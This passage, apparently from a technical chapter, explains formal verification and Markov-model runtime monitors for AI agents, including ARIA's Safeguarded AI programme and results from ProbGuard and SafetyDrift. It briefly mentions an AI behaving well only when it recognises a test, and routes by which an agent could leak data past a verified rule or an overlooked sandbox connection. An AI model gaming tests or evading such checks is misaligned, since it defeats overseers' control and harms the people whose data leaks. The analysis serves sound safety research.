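- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

These correspond to the environment model E, the property φ and the verification tool in the aisle example. For the booking agent, the specification might limit the probability that one supplier learns another's prices. The world model would have to describe who reads each message and what they could infer from it.

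Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support a strong guarantee. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only there. They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| | World model (levels 0 to 5) | Specification (levels 0 to 7) | Verifier (levels 0 to 10) |
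|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Lower middle | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: rules in plain language, interpreted by another AI system | 2: a standard set of tests |
| Upper middle | 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few properties | 8: a search of possible inputs with a known limit on what it has missed |
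| Highest | 5: none, because the property holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider only verifiers at level 8 or above strong enough. The aisle's requirement, a conflict probability of at most 0.003, is a level 3 specification, and a model checker that computes a sound upper bound reaches level 9. AJPF used a level 5 world model when it checked the rescue robot's decisions against every possible sensor input, so the check did not require knowledge of which inputs were realistic.

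Human behaviour is the hardest part of a world model for a general agent. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and proving the specification for each of them. Junges and colleagues treated the driver near the runway the same way. The drawback is caution, because if we assume a supplier might do anything with a message, almost every message counts as risky.

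### Is the world too complex to model?

Sceptics think the upper levels are out of reach for anything that affects people. Chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to use. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive a strong guarantee. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about proposals that depend on modelling human biology. The speaker compares them to demanding a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because about 40% of the RNA is still unknown.

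Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this objection. They note that even with a perfect model of physics, one could not determine whether a molecule is toxic without further facts about human cells. They still think it fails, for three reasons.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Bian and Abate's bound for Markov chains has the same form. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, a 99% guarantee requires ε to be at most about 0.00001. It is hard to see how anyone would establish that bound for a model of the people who write to a booking agent.

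Another reason to think accurate world models are possible is that an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan against human interests. If such systems are possible, so are accurate world models. But this doesn't show that the models would be good enough for verification. The system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge may also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can audit.

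Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is right, and Paulson could defend ordinary program proofs in the same way. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a guarantee provides little assurance if nobody can check its assumptions.

Supporters also expect AI systems to become much better at proving theorems and at translating informal requirements into logic. That would make verification easier, but it would help less with the world model, because a better prover does not supply missing data on human cells or suppliers' intentions.

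The two sides disagree less about smaller problems. Dalrymple and colleagues list some that need no broad model of the world, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or using AI to translate programs between programming languages. The world model for the translation task consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

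### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The programme's original aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks its outputs.

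Both parts of the plan have changed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went from that work to software tools for modelling and proof. She now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. The programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

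The choice of cybersecurity makes sense given the difficulties with world models. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. A proof about a firewall can cover every message that could arrive, so nobody has to estimate how often attackers send each one. Ammann cites a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have so far required much more work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes AI can change this. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions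 of Android devices.

The revised plan mostly describes aims, so it provides little evidence yet about whether guarantees are feasible for AI agents themselves. According to the plan, as machines take over the search for proofs, the remaining risk would lie in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to review.

### Markov models learned from agents' actions

Other researchers have tried the much more modest approach of recording what an agent does, learning a Markov model from the recordings, and using the model to predict violations while the agent is running.

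*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models the behaviour of RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs, as a Markov decision process (MDP). The states are stages of the work, such as understanding the bug or trying a fix, and the actions are the agent's tools. AgentGuard counts the transitions between states, updates the MDP as the agent works, and passes it to the model checker Storm. An operator can then see the probability of a successful fix and the expected number of steps, and can stop an agent that appears to be repeating steps without progress. Developers have to define the states by hand. Koohestani presents the tool as a proof of concept and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

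The probability of success that AgentGuard reports is the highest that any strategy could achieve in the MDP. RepairAgent's actual strategy may be far from the best one, so its own probability of success may be lower. In the aisle example, the same query returns 0.999 even if the actual robot crosses without looking.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Pro2Guard*) learns a Markov chain whose probabilities include the agent's habits. Each state consists of the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether its time away has reached the limit. With the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on, so the chain gives that transition a probability of about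 17%. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state, and the monitor intervenes when the probability for the current state falls below a threshold.

They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that used the LLM GPT-4o mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
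| Stops the agent if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strict monitor that stops the agent prevents most unsafe behaviour, but also most of the agent's work. Warnings balance safety and useful work better. But a warning is only text added to the LLM's instructions, so the LLM may ignore it, whereas a shield would replace the unsafe action.

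Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, driving software that does not use an LLM. The monitor gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the only one without false alarms, the average warning came 6 to 16 seconds ahead in four scenarios and less than a second ahead in the other three. One of those warnings came 0.01 seconds before the violation, although the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to compute a result. The longest warning time in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far a signal is from breaking a rule, gave no advance warning in three of the seven scenarios at two of its three settings.

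The team recorded only 30 runs for each task or scenario to build these models. An event that never occurs in 30 independent runs could still have a probability of almost 10%. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing the household probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. A margin of 0.1 is still more than thirty times the conflict limit in the aisle, and the guarantee would not cover model misspecification.

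### A monitor for data leaks

The booking agent resembles the agents studied in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026). Such an agent might read customers' emails, save them to a file and then send a summary to someone outside the company. Each step can look acceptable by itself, but together they leak private data. The model's state therefore records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. These have 60 possible combinations, which 12 rules sort into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

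They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, several times each. From 285 of the 357 recorded runs they learned a separate Markov chain for each of four kinds of task. The other 72 runs served as a test:

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flags risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| An LLM judges each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| An LLM judges each step with the last three for context | 57.9% | 47.1% |
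| Markov chains | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The Markov monitor gave its warnings 3.7 steps ahead on average, but this may reflect differences between the kinds of task rather than the success of the learned model. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs, compared with only 4 of 90 system-administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs.

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before the agent acts would catch 180 of the 186 violations and raise 20 false alarms in 171 safe runs. In a test set with the same proportions, it would catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raise 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly matching the Markov monitor's rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori did not include such a rule among their baselines, so the experiment does not show that tracking the agent's steps improves on knowing only the type of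 task.

If the kind of task determines nearly every alarm, that would also explain why their more accurate model of the steps did not improve the monitor. A statistical test rejected the Markov property, and a model that also used the previous risk level predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, up from 75.3%. But a monitor built on this model had the same detection and false-alarm rates as before.

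The program that labels most steps checks which tool the agent used but not what the agent wrote. It cannot distinguish an email containing raw customer data from one containing a properly anonymised summary, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless.

Pooling the four kinds of task into one chain causes a further error, as pooling bright and dark images did for the taxiway network. In the pooled chain, an agent at the "mild" risk level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while an agent at the "critical" level has only a 29.5% chance. The order is reversed because communication tasks dominate the "mild" level. Dhodapkar and Pishori corrected this by fitting a separate chain for each kind of task.

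Filters for private data also make mistakes, and the mistakes may be related. Suppose the booking agent's emails pass through two filters, each of which misses 2% of the messages that contain confidential prices. Both filters fail on 0.04% of these messages if their misses are independent, but on 2% if they miss the same ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are related. For these two filters, the bound would be 2%. The method still needs correct error rates for the filters. On benchmarks for tool-using agents, the paper reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

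### What carries over from robots

The same calculations carry over easily to software agents. ProbGuard uses the same model checker as the aisle example, and its Markov chains are small enough to solve in under a second.

Calibrated probabilities transfer much less well. Lyons and colleagues could measure a robot's motion errors on short drives and use them to predict how a new mission would go, because the motors and wheels stayed the same. A Markov chain learned from an agent's recorded actions combines the LLM's behaviour with that of everything the agent interacts with. If the developer replaces the LLM or the supplier redesigns its website, the probabilities may change, and the chain does not show which part is out of date.

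The aisle robot needs a month of crossings to show a conflict probability below 0.001, whereas a company could run thousands of copies of the booking agent on simulated emails in a day. But simulated emails test the agent only on messages its developers thought of. A hostile sender will look for a message that works, so past frequencies are of little use in predicting the next attack. It is safer to model the sender's choice without assigning it a probability.

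Decision checks like Fisher and Dennis's need a program with explicit beliefs and plans. An LLM has neither in a form that a model checker can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that extracting beliefs from such systems is difficult. Verifiers can still check the program around the LLM. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) mentions models in which the LLM may return any answer. Suppose the booking agent's program blocks external emails once the agent has opened the price list. A model checker can prove that the program enforces this rule whatever the LLM writes and whatever arrives in the inbox.

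The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to send the prices out. It could run a script with its own network connection, or copy the prices into a shared file and email them the next day in a new session that has not opened the list. Tests in a *sandbox*, a closed-off copy of the working environment, depend on a similar assumption. If the sandbox has a working internet connection that its builders overlooked, an action they meant to simulate can affect a real company. Engineers can check part of this assumption by monitoring outgoing traffic, as introspective environment modelling would require. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate AI agents, concludes that most work on monitoring offers such local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and evidence for auditors.

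Bounds on behaviour need the most adjustment. The aisle's invariant works because a forklift 20 metres away needs at least 8 seconds to arrive, which gives the robot time to brake. Software has no such natural limit, and one email can cause irreversible harm in a single step. Engineers can impose a limit, for example by holding every external email for ten minutes. The delay would give a monitor or a person time to stop a leak, but suppliers would wait longer for answers.
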